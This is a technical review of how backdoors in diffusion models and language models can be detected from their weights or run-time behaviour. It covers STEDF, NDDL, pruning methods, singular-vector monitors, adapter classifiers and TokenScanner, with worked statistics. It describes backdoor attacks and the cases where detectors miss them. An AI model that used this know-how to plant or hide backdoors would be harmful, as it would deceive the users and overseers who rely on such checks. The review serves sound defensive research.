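Li and colleagues tested STEDF on 1,000 benign prompts and 1,000 prompts containing the trigger for each of five attacks. The benign prompts came from DiffusionDB, a large public collection of prompts for text-to-image models. They compared STEDF with their own detector, NDDL, and three others. T2IShield uses cross-attention maps, NaviT2I uses neuron activations, and the black-box method in *UFID*, by Guan, Hu and colleagues, uses only the output images.

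The five attacks were BadT2I, EvilEdit, MasqLoRA, Rickrolling and STEBA, which used the phrase "A Object:" as its trigger. The main results are for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and an appendix reports the same test on SDXL. The table gives the accuracy of STEDF and NDDL, which is the share of the 2,000 prompts each detector classified correctly.

| Attack | STEDF, SD 1.5 | NDDL, SD 1.5 | STEDF, SDXL | NDDL, SDXL |
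|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| EvilEdit | 98.0% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MasqLoRA | 97.5% | 98.2% | 96.3% | 98.1% |
| Rickrolling | 96.2% | 98.2% | 96.5% | 97.3% |
| STEBA | 89.3% | 96.8% | 83.3% | 97.2% |

STEDF did well on every attack except STEBA. It beat NDDL on BadT2I in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on EvilEdit in SDXL, and it beat the other three detectors in every test. These results are useful support for STEDF because they come from a group that had no part in *STEDiff* and was promoting a rival method.

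Some of the differences between STEDF and NDDL could be due to chance. On BadT2I in Stable Diffusion 1.5, STEDF made 14 errors in 2,000 prompts and NDDL made 20, an order that another random sample of prompts could easily reverse. The differences were far larger than chance would explain on Rickrolling, where STEDF made 76 errors and NDDL made 36, and on STEBA, where STEDF made 214 and NDDL made 64.

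Accuracy also combines false alarms and misses, and the difference matters a great deal to a service that wants to block triggered prompts. STEDF made 214 errors on STEBA. If all of them were false alarms, it flagged 21.4% of the benign prompts and caught every triggered one. If they were all misses, it raised no false alarms but let 21.4% of the triggered prompts through.

STEDF's result on STEBA is weak, even though the attack and the detector come from the same paper. This may be because STEBA avoids much of the redundant training that leaves the traces STEDF looks for in the weights and across time steps. But STEBA was also the hardest attack for all the other detectors, on both models. On SDXL, NaviT2I scored 70.8% on STEBA, compared with 84.1% to 96.2% on the other four attacks. T2IShield and UFID also scored lower on STEBA. None of these three detectors looks for enrichment, so STEBA's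 triggered prompts seem to be hard to recognise in general.

Another possible reason is that the trigger sometimes failed. A triggered prompt that produces an ordinary picture may look benign to a detector, but the test still counts it as a bad case. Failed triggers could explain only part of STEDF's result, since NDDL made just 64 errors on the same attack, provided that NDDL reacts to the backdoor and not simply to the trigger's unusual words. A tester could check this by running the triggered prompts through a clean model. A detector that still flagged them would be responding to the text, because a clean model has no backdoor.

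Li and colleagues also report the AUROC, to remove the effect of the threshold. STEDF's AUROC is always within 0.4 percentage points of its accuracy, and the largest difference for any detector on these two models is 1.7 points. This is odd for detectors that give continuous scores. If the scores of benign and triggered prompts followed two bell curves of equal width, an accuracy of 89.3% at the best threshold would correspond to an AUROC of about 96%, but the table lists 89.6%.

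Calculating AUROC from the detectors' yes-or-no decisions instead of their scores would produce a close match with accuracy. With only two possible scores, AUROC is the average of the share of triggered prompts flagged and the share of benign prompts passed, which equals accuracy when the test has equal numbers of each. Other score distributions could produce the same match, so it doesn't prove there was a mistake. But the AUROC figures may offer little evidence about how STEDF would perform at a different threshold.

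The main table for diffusion transformers, which covers Rickrolling on Stable Diffusion 3.5, includes neither STEDF nor T2IShield. NDDL scored 91.2% there, NaviT2I 83.8% and UFID 42.2%, which is worse than chance. A separate test on PixArt-α, another diffusion transformer, also leaves out STEDF. The comparison therefore provides no evidence that STEDF works on this newer architecture. NDDL and NaviT2I scored lower than they did on U-Nets, which suggests that U-Net results may not carry over.

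### How NDDL detects a triggered prompt

Unlike STEDF, NDDL (Normal Diffusion Dynamics Learning) uses no statistic of the weights. It learns how the suspect model behaves on benign prompts and checks for departures from that behaviour. The user needs full access to the model and a limited set of benign prompts, but doesn't need a base model or examples of backdoors.

At each sampling step, NDDL records the model's cross-attention proportions, the half-finished latent and the predicted noise. These are large arrays, so it reduces them to a shorter list of numbers, $r_t$. For cross-attention, the list includes how much attention each token receives and how concentrated the attention is. The concentration measure is the entropy

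$$H = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n \log a_n$$

where $a_n$ is the share of attention that one position in the image gives to token $n$. The entropy is zero if a single token receives all the attention and highest if all $N$ tokens receive equal shares. For the latent and the noise, the list includes the size of each channel, the balance between coarse and fine detail, and the amount of change since the previous step.

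A small neural network then learns to predict the next list from the current one. Its prediction is

$$\hat r_{t+1} = r_t + G(r_t, t)$$

where $G$ is the network's estimate of the change. It trains only on benign prompts, so it learns what normally happens at each step. When a new prompt arrives, NDDL compares the prediction with what the model actually did:

$$E_t = \frac{1}{d}\,\lVert r_{t+1} - \hat r_{t+1}\rVert_2^2$$

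Here $d$ is the number of values in the list. NDDL averages this error over short windows of consecutive steps and uses the highest average as the prompt's score.

The windows keep a short disturbance from disappearing in the overall average. Suppose the error is normally 1 but rises to 10 for five of the 50 sampling steps. The average over all 50 steps is 1.9, while the average over a five-step window that covers the disturbance is 10. In Li and colleagues' experiments on BadT2I, short windows also worked better than single steps, where random variation has more influence.

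The paper gives a simple argument for why prediction errors should reveal a trigger. Suppose the predictor is always within $\eta$ of the model's normal next state, and the trigger shifts the model a distance $\lVert\delta\rVert$ away from that state. The prediction error is then at most $\eta$ on a benign prompt and at least $\lVert\delta\rVert - \eta$ on a triggered one, because the predictor's own error can cancel at most $\eta$ of the shift. The two ranges cannot overlap if $\lVert\delta\rVert > 2\eta$.

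This argument assumes that the predictor is as accurate on the states a trigger produces as on ordinary ones. But the predictor was trained only on benign prompts, so a trigger may produce states unlike those in its training data, where its error could be larger than $\eta$. The inequality is therefore not a guarantee, although the larger error may well help detection in practice, since a worse prediction raises the score.

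The experiments are stronger evidence, and in them NDDL's accuracy depended heavily on combining its measurements. On BadT2I, where guessing gives 50%, cross-attention alone had an accuracy of 63.5%, the latent 59.5% and the noise 58.7%. Cross-attention and the latent together reached 89.8%, and all three reached 99%. Li and colleagues also tried using the raw differences between neighbouring steps, without a learned model of what is normal, and this was the weakest variant in that experiment.

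Of the 50 time steps, steps 16 to 30 were the most informative and the first 15 were the least, probably because the trigger had not yet had much effect on the image. In the last 20 steps, the large changes in benign images may have hidden some of the effect. *STEDiff* also emphasises a small subset of time steps, but its claim concerns the steps that matter when an attacker plants a backdoor, which may not be the steps at which a detector can best recognise it.

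NDDL sets its threshold from benign prompts alone. It fits a bell curve to their scores and flags anything above

$$\lambda = \mu + m\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $m$ a number that the user chooses. If the scores really follow a bell curve, $m = 3$ flags about 0.13% of benign prompts. But each score is the maximum over several windows, and maxima often have a longer upper tail than a bell curve does. The actual false-positive rate could then be several times higher, so a user should measure it on benign prompts that played no part in setting the threshold.

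### Why a weight statistic cannot sort prompts

Li and colleagues describe STEDF as a method for distinguishing malicious models from benign ones, but they score it on how well it distinguishes prompts. Enrichment can contribute directly only to the first task, because it is computed from the model's weights, which are the same for all 2,000 prompts in a test.

Suppose, for example, that a detector adds a weight statistic $s(\theta)$ to a run-time measurement $u(p,\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the model and $p$ the prompt:

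$$S(p) = a\,s(\theta) + b\,u(p,\theta)$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ set the importance of each feature. For two prompts on the same model, the difference in score is

$$S(p_1) - S(p_2) = b\left[u(p_1,\theta) - u(p_2,\theta)\right]$$

The weight statistic cancels out, so removing it would leave the ranking of the prompts, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. A detector that used only the weight statistic would give every prompt the same score, resulting in an AUROC of 0.5 and an accuracy of 50%.

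STEDF may combine its features differently, but the weight statistic would still be the same for every prompt. STEDF's 99.3% accuracy on BadT2I must therefore come from something that varies with the prompt, presumably the measurement across time steps. Enrichment could help indirectly, by identifying the layers where a run-time measurement is most informative or by helping to choose a threshold for each model.

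Run-time measurements alone could explain two of STEDF's other results. Rickrolling changes only the text encoder, so every statistic of the U-Net's weights is the same as in the clean model. STEDF still classified 96.2% of the Rickrolling prompts correctly in Stable Diffusion 1.5. EvilEdit rewrites the key and value matrices directly instead of training them over thousands of steps, so there is no long build-up of gradients, yet STEDF scored 98%. These figures therefore don't show that enrichment reveals either attack.

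A weight statistic would seem to sort prompts perfectly if a tester ran all the benign prompts on a clean model and all the triggered prompts on a backdoored one. The detector could score 100% just by telling the two models apart, without examining any prompts. Li and colleagues' procedure for NDDL runs all the prompts on one target model, and a fair comparison would test STEDF the same way.

That leaves two plausible explanations of the published figures. STEDF may originally have judged whole models, in which case Li and colleagues had to adapt it, and the 99.8% and 99.3% measure different abilities. Or STEDF may have judged prompts from the start, which would make the figures more comparable, though one is a detection rate and the other an accuracy. In that case, neither figure would measure how often STEDF recognises a backdoored checkpoint without knowing the trigger.

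An inspector cannot get around this by running a prompt detector on many ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the detector should pass them all even if the model has a backdoor. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of benign prompts, a thousand prompts would produce about ten alarms whether or not the model has a backdoor. An inspector who rejected every model that raised at least one alarm would therefore reject almost every clean model.

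Prompt detection is useful when a company runs a model as an online service. Guan and colleagues designed UFID partly for such services, where users send prompts but never receive the model's weights. The company can check each prompt as it arrives, including the rare one that contains a trigger. Someone deciding whether to download a checkpoint has no incoming prompts to check.

Li and colleagues tested STEDF on ten thousand prompts, but apparently on only about six backdoored versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, since they used one trigger for four of the attacks and two for BadT2I. That many prompts can establish quite precisely how STEDF performs on those six models, but provides much less evidence about other models, which might have a different trigger, learning rate or number of training steps.

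To measure model-level detection, a tester would need many separate checkpoints, both clean and backdoored, and would count one decision per checkpoint. The clean checkpoints should include benign fine-tunes, especially models personalised on a single subject, since these also concentrate their changes in a few layers. If the detector runs prompts, it should use the same trigger-free prompts for every model. A high score under these conditions would be direct evidence that STEDF can screen downloaded models. Repeating the test without the weight statistic would show how much enrichment contributes.

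### From a detection rate to a list of alarms

Even a true model-level detection rate of 99.8% would not mean that an alarm is 99.8% likely to be right. Imagine a hub with 10,000 checkpoints, 10 of them backdoored, and a detector that catches 99.8% of backdoored files and wrongly flags 0.2% of clean ones. The second rate is an assumption, chosen only because it makes the detector equally good on both kinds of file. The expected numbers of true and false alarms are

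$$10 \times 0.998 \approx 10, \qquad 9{,}990 \times 0.002 \approx 20$$

The detector would raise about 30 alarms on the hub, and only a third of them would be real. If the false-positive rate were 2% instead, the detector would still find about 10 backdoors but also flag about 200 clean files, so only about one alarm in 21 would be real.

The published detection rate of 99.8% is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Raising it to 100% would barely change either result, but reducing the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.2% would prevent about 180 false alarms at the hub.

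A detector with many false alarms can still be useful. In the first case, the hub could set aside 9,970 files and check only the remaining 30, where backdoors are over 300 times as common as in the whole collection. Staff could compare those files with their base models or ask the uploaders for the training data. With 210 files to check, the same work would take seven times as long. Automatically deleting every flagged file would be hard to defend in either case, because most of the deleted models would be clean.

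The results also depend on how common backdoors are, which a hub is unlikely to know. If 100 of the 10,000 files had backdoors, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.2% would raise about 100 true alarms and 20 false ones. If only one file had a backdoor, the detector would raise one true alarm and still about 20 false ones.

Prompt detectors have the same problem on a larger scale. STEDF's best accuracy in Li and colleagues' comparison was 99.3%. Suppose it were that accurate on both triggered and innocent prompts, and a service used it to screen a million prompts a day, 100 of which contained a trigger. It would catch about 99 of the triggered prompts and block about 7,000 innocent ones.

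Verifying a low false-positive rate also requires many clean checkpoints. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ clean checkpoints, we can be 95% confident that its true false-positive rate is below about $3/n$. Confirming a rate below 0.2% therefore takes about 1,500 clean checkpoints with no false alarms, and confirming a rate below 2% takes about 150. The checkpoints would have to resemble the hub's real contents, because 1,500 lightly tuned copies of Stable Diffusion would give little indication of how the detector treats a heavily modified model.

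## Which other statistics of the weights can reveal a backdoor?

Researchers have published several other weight statistics, and unlike STEDF's, their formulas are known in detail. Most of the evidence for them comes from image classifiers and language models. The main exception is a September 2026 scanner for diffusion adapters, which looks for backdoored files without knowing the trigger. One method needs only the suspect weights, while others also need a base model, some clean data or a collection of labelled adapters.

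### Channels that amplify their input

*Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) presents channel Lipschitz pruning, which needs only the suspect model's weights. In an image classifier, a trigger of a few pixels has to change the classification of a whole picture, so some part of the network must react very strongly to a small change. The method looks for channels that could react this strongly.

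A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify the difference between two inputs. If the constant is 5, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.5. The exact constant is hard to compute for a channel deep inside a network, but it has an upper bound:

$$\mathrm{Lip}\big(F_k^{(l)}\big) \le \lVert w_k^{(l)}\rVert \prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big)$$

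Here $F_k^{(l)}$ maps the input image to channel $k$ of layer $l$, and $w_k^{(l)}$ holds that channel's weights. The spectral norm $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the most that layer $i$ can stretch any input. The product over earlier layers is the same for every channel in a layer, so the method can ignore it and compare the channels' own weights. In a convolutional layer, it arranges each channel's weights as a matrix $W_k$ and flags the channel if

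$$\sigma(W_k) > \mu + u\,s$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of these norms within the layer and $u$ is a number that the user chooses.

Suppose a layer has 21 channels. Ten have a norm of 0.8, ten have a norm of 1.2 and one has a norm of 3. The mean is 1.10 and the standard deviation 0.47, so with $u = 3$ the threshold is 2.50 and the method flags the last channel. Adding two more channels with a norm of 3 would raise the mean to 1.26 and the standard deviation to 0.70. The threshold would then be 3.36, and the method would flag none of the channels.

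Zheng and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They pruned the flagged channels by setting their weights to zero. The average success rate of seven attacks fell from 98.72% to 2.81%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 94.03% to 93.36%. The procedure took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor. A $u$ between 3 and 4 worked for most architectures, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which did not work for the others.

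These results show that the flagged channels included the ones the backdoor needed, but not that clean networks have no flagged channels. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) counts 4,810 neurons in a ResNet-18, treating each convolutional channel as a neuron. If the norms followed a bell curve, about 0.13% of the channels (six or seven) would exceed the threshold at $u = 3$ without any backdoor. Pruning a few harmless channels does little damage, but an inspector who took any flagged channel as proof of a backdoor would reject nearly every clean model.

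Zheng and colleagues tested only classifiers, and their reasoning fits text-to-image models less well. A trigger word may change the input more than a patch does, because its embedding may be far from that of the word it replaces. The bound also doesn't extend neatly to attention layers, which multiply parts of the signal together.

### Neurons with unusually large weights

A simpler statistic is the norm of each neuron's weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) found that neurons with larger norms contribute more to the backdoor in image classifiers. Its defence, FT-SAM, trains the model further on clean data in a way that shrinks these norms.

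A large norm is ambiguous, since a network also needs large weights for important ordinary features. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, therefore compare the norm of each filter, the set of weights that computes one channel, with the filter's importance for clean pictures. They define the importance of filter $j$ as

$$c_j = L(\theta_{-j}) - L(\theta)$$

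where $L$ is the average loss on clean pictures and $\theta_{-j}$ is the model without that filter. Weight decay shrinks weights that do little useful work, so norm and importance should rise together. A backdoor filter breaks this pattern because it holds large weights for the trigger but does little for clean pictures. In the backdoored classifiers that Li, Jiang and Yi examined, most backdoor filters did have larger norms than clean filters of equal importance.

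Their detector requires a small set of clean pictures and some extra training. It trains the model to do badly on those pictures while weight decay continues, which shrinks clean neurons faster than backdoor neurons. It then checks how well the rank order of the norms matches the rank order of importance, before and after, and flags the model if

$$\frac{\rho(\theta_s)}{\rho(\theta)} \le \delta$$

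where $\rho$ is the rank correlation, $\theta_s$ the model after the extra training and $\delta$ the threshold. In a clean model all the neurons shrink at similar rates, so the correlation should survive. If it fell from 0.6 to 0.15, the ratio would be 0.25 and a threshold of 0.5 would flag the model.

The method assumes that the attacker trained with weight decay or something similar. Even then, some advanced attacks produce backdoor filters with small norms, which are hard to tell from filters that do nothing. Li, Jiang and Yi tested the method only on classifiers. The denoising loss could replace the classification loss in a diffusion model, but without a base model the norms would mostly reflect the original training.

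### Adding noise to the weights

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) disturbs the weights and observes how the model fails. Wu and Wang multiply each neuron's weights by $1+\delta$ and its bias, a constant added to the neuron's input, by $1+\xi$. The method searches for the most damaging set of small changes:

$$\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in\,[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]^n} L\big((1+\delta)\odot w,\;(1+\xi)\odot b\big)$$

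Here $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases of the $n$ neurons, $L$ is the loss on clean pictures and $\epsilon$ limits the size of each change. The symbol $\odot$ means that each factor applies to its own neuron.

A backdoor neuron is almost inactive on clean pictures, but increasing its weight and bias can activate it without the trigger. In Wu and Wang's tests, backdoored classifiers made more errors than a clean one at the same $\epsilon$, mostly by predicting the attacker's target class. The search for sensitive neurons needed only 500 clean pictures, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, because it adjusts 4,810 neurons instead of 11 million weights. Pruning the most sensitive neurons reduced the success rates of six attacks by an average of 96 percentage points and reduced accuracy by 1.5 points.

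*BAN* (2024) uses the same idea for detection. It optimises noise on the neurons' weights to activate a possible backdoor, according to *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Koffas and colleagues, 2025). Earlier detectors searched the input pixels for a trigger and often had to repeat the search for every class.

ANP is one of the few methods of this kind that researchers have tried on diffusion models, and the results were poor. Chou and colleagues added noise to the weights of models with their BadDiffusion backdoor, hoping that the models would start to produce the target image. They measured success by the mean squared error between the output and the true target, which an inspector wouldn't have. Larger noise usually lowered this error, but the error exploded when they raised the learning rate of the search from 0.0001 to 0.0002. An inspector can count which class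 a classifier's errors favour, but can't do the same for a diffusion model because it has no short list of possible outputs.

*Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024) tested whether ANP could remove a backdoor from a diffusion model that protects a classifier. ANP had the full clean training set, far more data than Wu and Wang needed. In one setting, getting the attack success rate below 20% reduced the classifier's accuracy on clean inputs to less than 25%. The paper attributes this to the backdoor and normal denoising depending on the same neurons, so that pruning damages both. If this is typical of diffusion models, any method that looks for separate backdoor neurons will work poorly on them.

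### Twelve attacks against seventeen defences

Xu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these methods on image classifiers. They tested 12 existing attacks against 17 defences. Nine of the defences remove backdoors by pruning or retraining the model, and the other eight detect backdoored models or inputs, or intervene during training. Some of the attacks use triggers that people can't see, and others keep the network's internal representations of triggered and ordinary pictures similar.

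On CIFAR-10, each of the 12 attacks failed against at least one of the nine removal methods, meaning its success rate was below 60% after the defence. The table gives the success rates of five attacks on ResNet-18.

| Attack | No defence | Channel Lipschitz pruning | ANP | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 49.02% | 1.06% | 2.84% |
| Blend | 100% | 0.54% | 0.33% | 1.73% |
| WaNet | 99.37% | 2.12% | 0.49% | 1.03% |
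| Narcissus | 99.64% | 97.82% | 49.18% | 23.98% |
| Adap-blend | 99.67% | 99.62% | 67.73% | 22.40% |

Channel Lipschitz pruning almost eliminated WaNet, which hides its trigger by warping the picture slightly, but had no real effect on Adap-blend, which hides its traces inside the network. FT-SAM was the most effective defence overall, but unlike channel Lipschitz pruning, it needs clean data.

To explain why the removal methods work so often, Xu and colleagues measured how much each of 512 neurons changed when they added the trigger to a picture. A few neurons in the backdoored models changed far more than any in the clean models. An inspector can't repeat this measurement without the trigger, but channel norms and weight noise can serve as rough substitutes.

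The experiment pruned every model without first deciding whether it had a backdoor, so the figures in the table measure removal, not detection. WaNet's fall to 2.12% means that the trigger rarely worked after pruning, not that the method identified 98% of WaNet models. Adap-blend's 99.62% is more informative about detection. If a backdoor survives the pruning of all the flagged channels, those channels were not essential to it, and the same statistic would probably detect that attack poorly.

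The results also vary with the set-up. Zheng and colleagues reported that channel Lipschitz pruning reduced BadNets' success rate to 1.38% on the same architecture and data, compared with 49.02% here. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, which has larger images, WaNet's success rate after the same pruning was 99.78%, and AdvDoor's stayed above 60% against all three removal methods tested. The finding that every attack fails against at least one removal method therefore holds for CIFAR-10 but not for the larger images. It also doesn't cover the attack that Xu and colleagues designed to resist weight inspection.

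### Singular vectors of the weight difference

An inspector who has the base model can examine the weight difference directly. Singular value decomposition splits it into a sum of simple parts:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \Delta W\,a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^{\top} a)\,u_i$$

The second equation gives the effect on the layer's input $a$. Each part responds to one input direction, $v_i$, and pushes the output along one direction, $u_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ sets the part's strength, and the parts are ordered from strongest to weakest.

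A narrow new behaviour tends to appear among the largest singular values of the weight change because its training repeats similar inputs and corrections, so the updates add up in one direction. Updates from varied training spread over many directions. Suppose benign fine-tuning contributes 900 parts, each with a singular value of 1, and a backdoor contributes one separate part with a singular value of 10. The squared singular values add up to the sum of the squared weight changes, which is 1,000. The backdoor accounts for only 100 of that, but its singular value is ten times as large as any other. The example assumes that the benign change is spread out, which is often not true of a model personalised on one subject.

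In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) applied this idea to language models. They took the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices per layer and measured how closely the model's activations aligned with them. Their monitor records the normal range of alignment for each direction and flags any input whose alignment falls outside it. They tested it on backdoored models that refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present. In eight of nine set-ups, the monitor flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations and fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. In the ninth, it flagged only 66.67% of triggered conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect this was because the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" were common in the ordinary conversations used to set the ranges.

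In one poisoned model, a direction that clearly separated triggered prompts from others ranked twelfth by singular value, so an inspector who looked only at the first direction could have missed it. Having the base model also matters. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the finished weights instead of their difference from the base model's weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

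The monitor checks inputs as they arrive, so it cannot detect a backdoor in a checkpoint until someone uses the trigger. A strong direction isn't suspicious by itself, because in popular language models without known backdoors, the same method found directions for mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, used singular vectors to judge whole models. The backdoor in this study made a small code-writing model send its web requests to a different address. A script compares each vector with every word fragment in the model's vocabulary and lists the fragments that the fine-tuning affected most. Because the strongest vectors contain only part of the change, the script also lists what the last layer's feed-forward block now adds to its output. A language model then reads this one-page summary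 with a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, a false-positive rate of 2.2%. It described the planted change correctly in all 40 cases. When Bulut removed the lines of the summary that showed the backdoor, the reviewer flagged none of the 47, so its verdicts depended on the weights. A short rule-based script that read the same summary did almost as well, and the difference could have been due to chance.

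These results also show that the top singular vectors can miss most of the change to the weights. In three of the models used to develop the method, the 16 strongest vectors of a feed-forward output matrix held only 15% to 19% of the squared change in the median layer. When Bulut used LoRA adapters instead of full fine-tuning, the reviewer flagged none of 48 backdoored files. Neither Bulut nor Zhong and Raghunathan tested diffusion models.

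### Classifiers trained on adapters

A detector can learn to distinguish clean files from backdoored ones using labelled examples, instead of relying on a statistic chosen by hand. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) does this for language-model adapters. Its detector reduces each adapter to 20 numbers, whereas an earlier detector, PEFTGuard, learns from the adapter's parameters as a whole.

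The numbers come from four attention matrices in a single layer, with five statistics for each. Two measure size: the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ and the overall norm of the weight difference. Two measure concentration:

$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_j \pi_j \log \pi_j, \quad \pi_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_k \sigma_k}$$

If four singular values are equal, $E$ is 0.25 and the entropy $H$ is 1.39. If they are 7, 1, 1 and 1, $E$ rises to 0.70 and $H$ falls to 0.94. The fifth statistic, kurtosis, is high when a few entries of the weight difference are much larger than the rest. The decision comes from a logistic regression, which multiplies each of the 20 numbers by a learned coefficient, adds the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

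Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of three small language models, using 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters per detector. Each detector correctly classified 50 new benign and 50 new poisoned adapters. Zero false alarms among 50 benign adapters is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 6%. The new poisoned adapters also used the same two kinds of trigger as the training examples, so the test is weak evidence that the detectors would catch unfamiliar attacks.

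No single statistic explains the perfect scores. The largest singular value alone had an average AUROC of only 0.62 to 0.65, depending on the model. Kurtosis reached 0.98 on Llama, but $E$ was the best statistic on Qwen and $H$ was the best on Gemma. A detector trained for one model family therefore can't simply be used on another.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, had the same problem within a single family. The statistic was the spread of update sizes across an adapter's matrices:

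$$s = \mathrm{std}_m\!\left(\frac{\lVert \Delta W_m\rVert_F}{c_m}\right)$$

where the numerator is the norm of matrix $m$'s weight difference and $c_m$ corrects for the matrix's dimensions. It separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, but its AUROC fell to 0.65 on the 7-billion version. On the larger model, the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. Thresholds did not carry over between adapter ranks either. The threshold for rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

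These studies used language models. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) trains classifiers on the weights of diffusion adapters, but they recognise what kind of subject an adapter was trained to draw, not whether it has a backdoor. The training set consists of harmless adapters with known subjects. A similar classifier might help identify a backdoor's target, though the paper doesn't test this.

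### Scanning the vocabulary of a diffusion adapter

Bulut's script works on the output side of a language model, where the model produces words. A diffusion model outputs an estimate of noise, but words enter its U-Net through the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses this to search for the trigger, by measuring how strongly an adapter's changes respond to each token in the vocabulary.

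Their reasoning builds on the rank-one change that a repeated trigger leaves in a key or value matrix. If the trigger's embedding is close to $\bar h$ in all $n$ poisoned samples, the response of that change to a token with embedding $h$ is approximately

$$\Delta W\,h \approx -\eta\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\Big)\big(\bar h^{\top}h\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\delta_i$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output for sample $i$. The trigger should respond most strongly, but related words can score highly too, such as "fashionable" if the trigger is "fashion". In Liu and Zhang's experiments, the trigger generally moved up the ranking as more of the training prompts contained it.

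The scanner inserts each token into four short prompts and computes its embedding $h$ with the base text encoder. The token's U-Net score is

$$S(w) = \mathrm{median}\big(\lVert \Delta W_K h\rVert_2\,\lVert \Delta W_V h\rVert_2\big)$$

where the median is over the prompts and the cross-attention layers. If the adapter also changes the text encoder, a second score measures how far it moves the token's embedding. The scanner generates no images and needs at most a few seconds per adapter, once the model is loaded.

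The method scores the whole adapter by dividing the sum of the five highest U-Net scores by the sum of the 20 highest. This ratio is 0.25 if all 20 scores are equal, and 50/65, or 0.77, if the top five are 10 and the other 15 are 1. For the text encoder, the method uses the largest movement of any token. It flags any value at or above the 90th percentile for benign reference adapters, so it needs no labelled backdoors.

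Liu and Zhang tested 840 backdoored adapters from seven attack settings and 840 popular public ones that they treated as benign, mainly for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The scanner detected 96.55% of the backdoored adapters and wrongly flagged 10.95% of the benign ones, with an AUROC of 0.96. It detected every Rickrolling and MasqLoRA adapter but only 80% of those made with VillanDiffusion. These results are much better evidence for model-level detection than the published figures for STEDF, because each decision is about a different file and the scanner is never given a known trigger.

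They also trained benign adapters in the same way as the backdoored ones, and the scanner flagged none of them, so it was not simply detecting the attackers' training settings. The false alarms came from the public adapters. Many benign adapters have an activation word that makes the model generate their subject, and Liu and Zhang found in a related experiment that such words produce strong responses too.

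The false-positive rate would be a serious problem on a large hub. If 10 of 10,000 adapters were backdoored, the scanner would find nearly all 10 but also flag about 1,100 clean files. Raising the threshold to the 95th percentile would halve the false alarms but lower the detection rate to 84.29%. The scanner also lists the most suspicious tokens, which makes alarms easier to check. For 99.4% of the backdoored adapters, at least part of the trigger was among the top five. Staff could try five tokens per flagged file, paying special attention to any that the uploader hadn't advertised.

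Liu and Zhang also ran a small test on two diffusion transformers, Hunyuan-DiT and SANA. For three of the four triggers, the scanner caught every backdoored adapter at a false-positive rate of 10%. The fourth trigger, "pass=9071", raised the scores of more than 900 neighbouring tokens, so the top five tokens no longer stood out. Detection returned to 100% when Liu and Zhang compared the top 1,000 tokens with the top 4,000, but an inspector wouldn't know in advance to make that change. Both models have separate cross-attention layers and Stable Diffusion 3.5 doesn't, so the result may not apply to it.

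For full checkpoints, Liu and Zhang subtract the base model's weights and use the same token scores to judge individual prompts. These scores can tell prompts apart because they depend on the prompt's tokens, not only on the weights. The average AUROC across 15 attack settings was 0.993. It was 0.999 for EvilEdit, which edits the weights directly, so a strong response to the trigger doesn't require gradients to accumulate over many training steps. These tests used prompts that contained the trigger, and they don't establish how often the vocabulary scan would recognise a backdoored full checkpoint without such a prompt.

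## When does the signal in the weights fail?

Most of the methods above need the right weights and a clean copy to compare them with, and an inspector may lack either. Even when the inspector has both, the backdoor's trace can be small or hidden by other changes to the weights. Researchers have measured some of these failures, while others are predictions from the arithmetic or the design of an attack.

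### Backdoors in the text encoder

Rickrolling retrains only the text encoder, so an inspector has to compare the encoder's weights with the base model's as well as the U-Net's.

Newer models have more encoders to check. SDXL has two, Stable Diffusion 3 has three and HiDream-I1 has four. In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in the encoders of Stable Diffusion 3. They retrained each encoder separately and compared the possible combinations of altered and clean ones. The number of encoders an attacker had to alter depended on whether the backdoor was meant to replace the whole picture, change its style, swap an object or change an action. An inspector who finds one encoder clean therefore can't assume that the others are. Users also treat encoders as interchangeable, so an encoder may come from a different uploader than the rest of the model.

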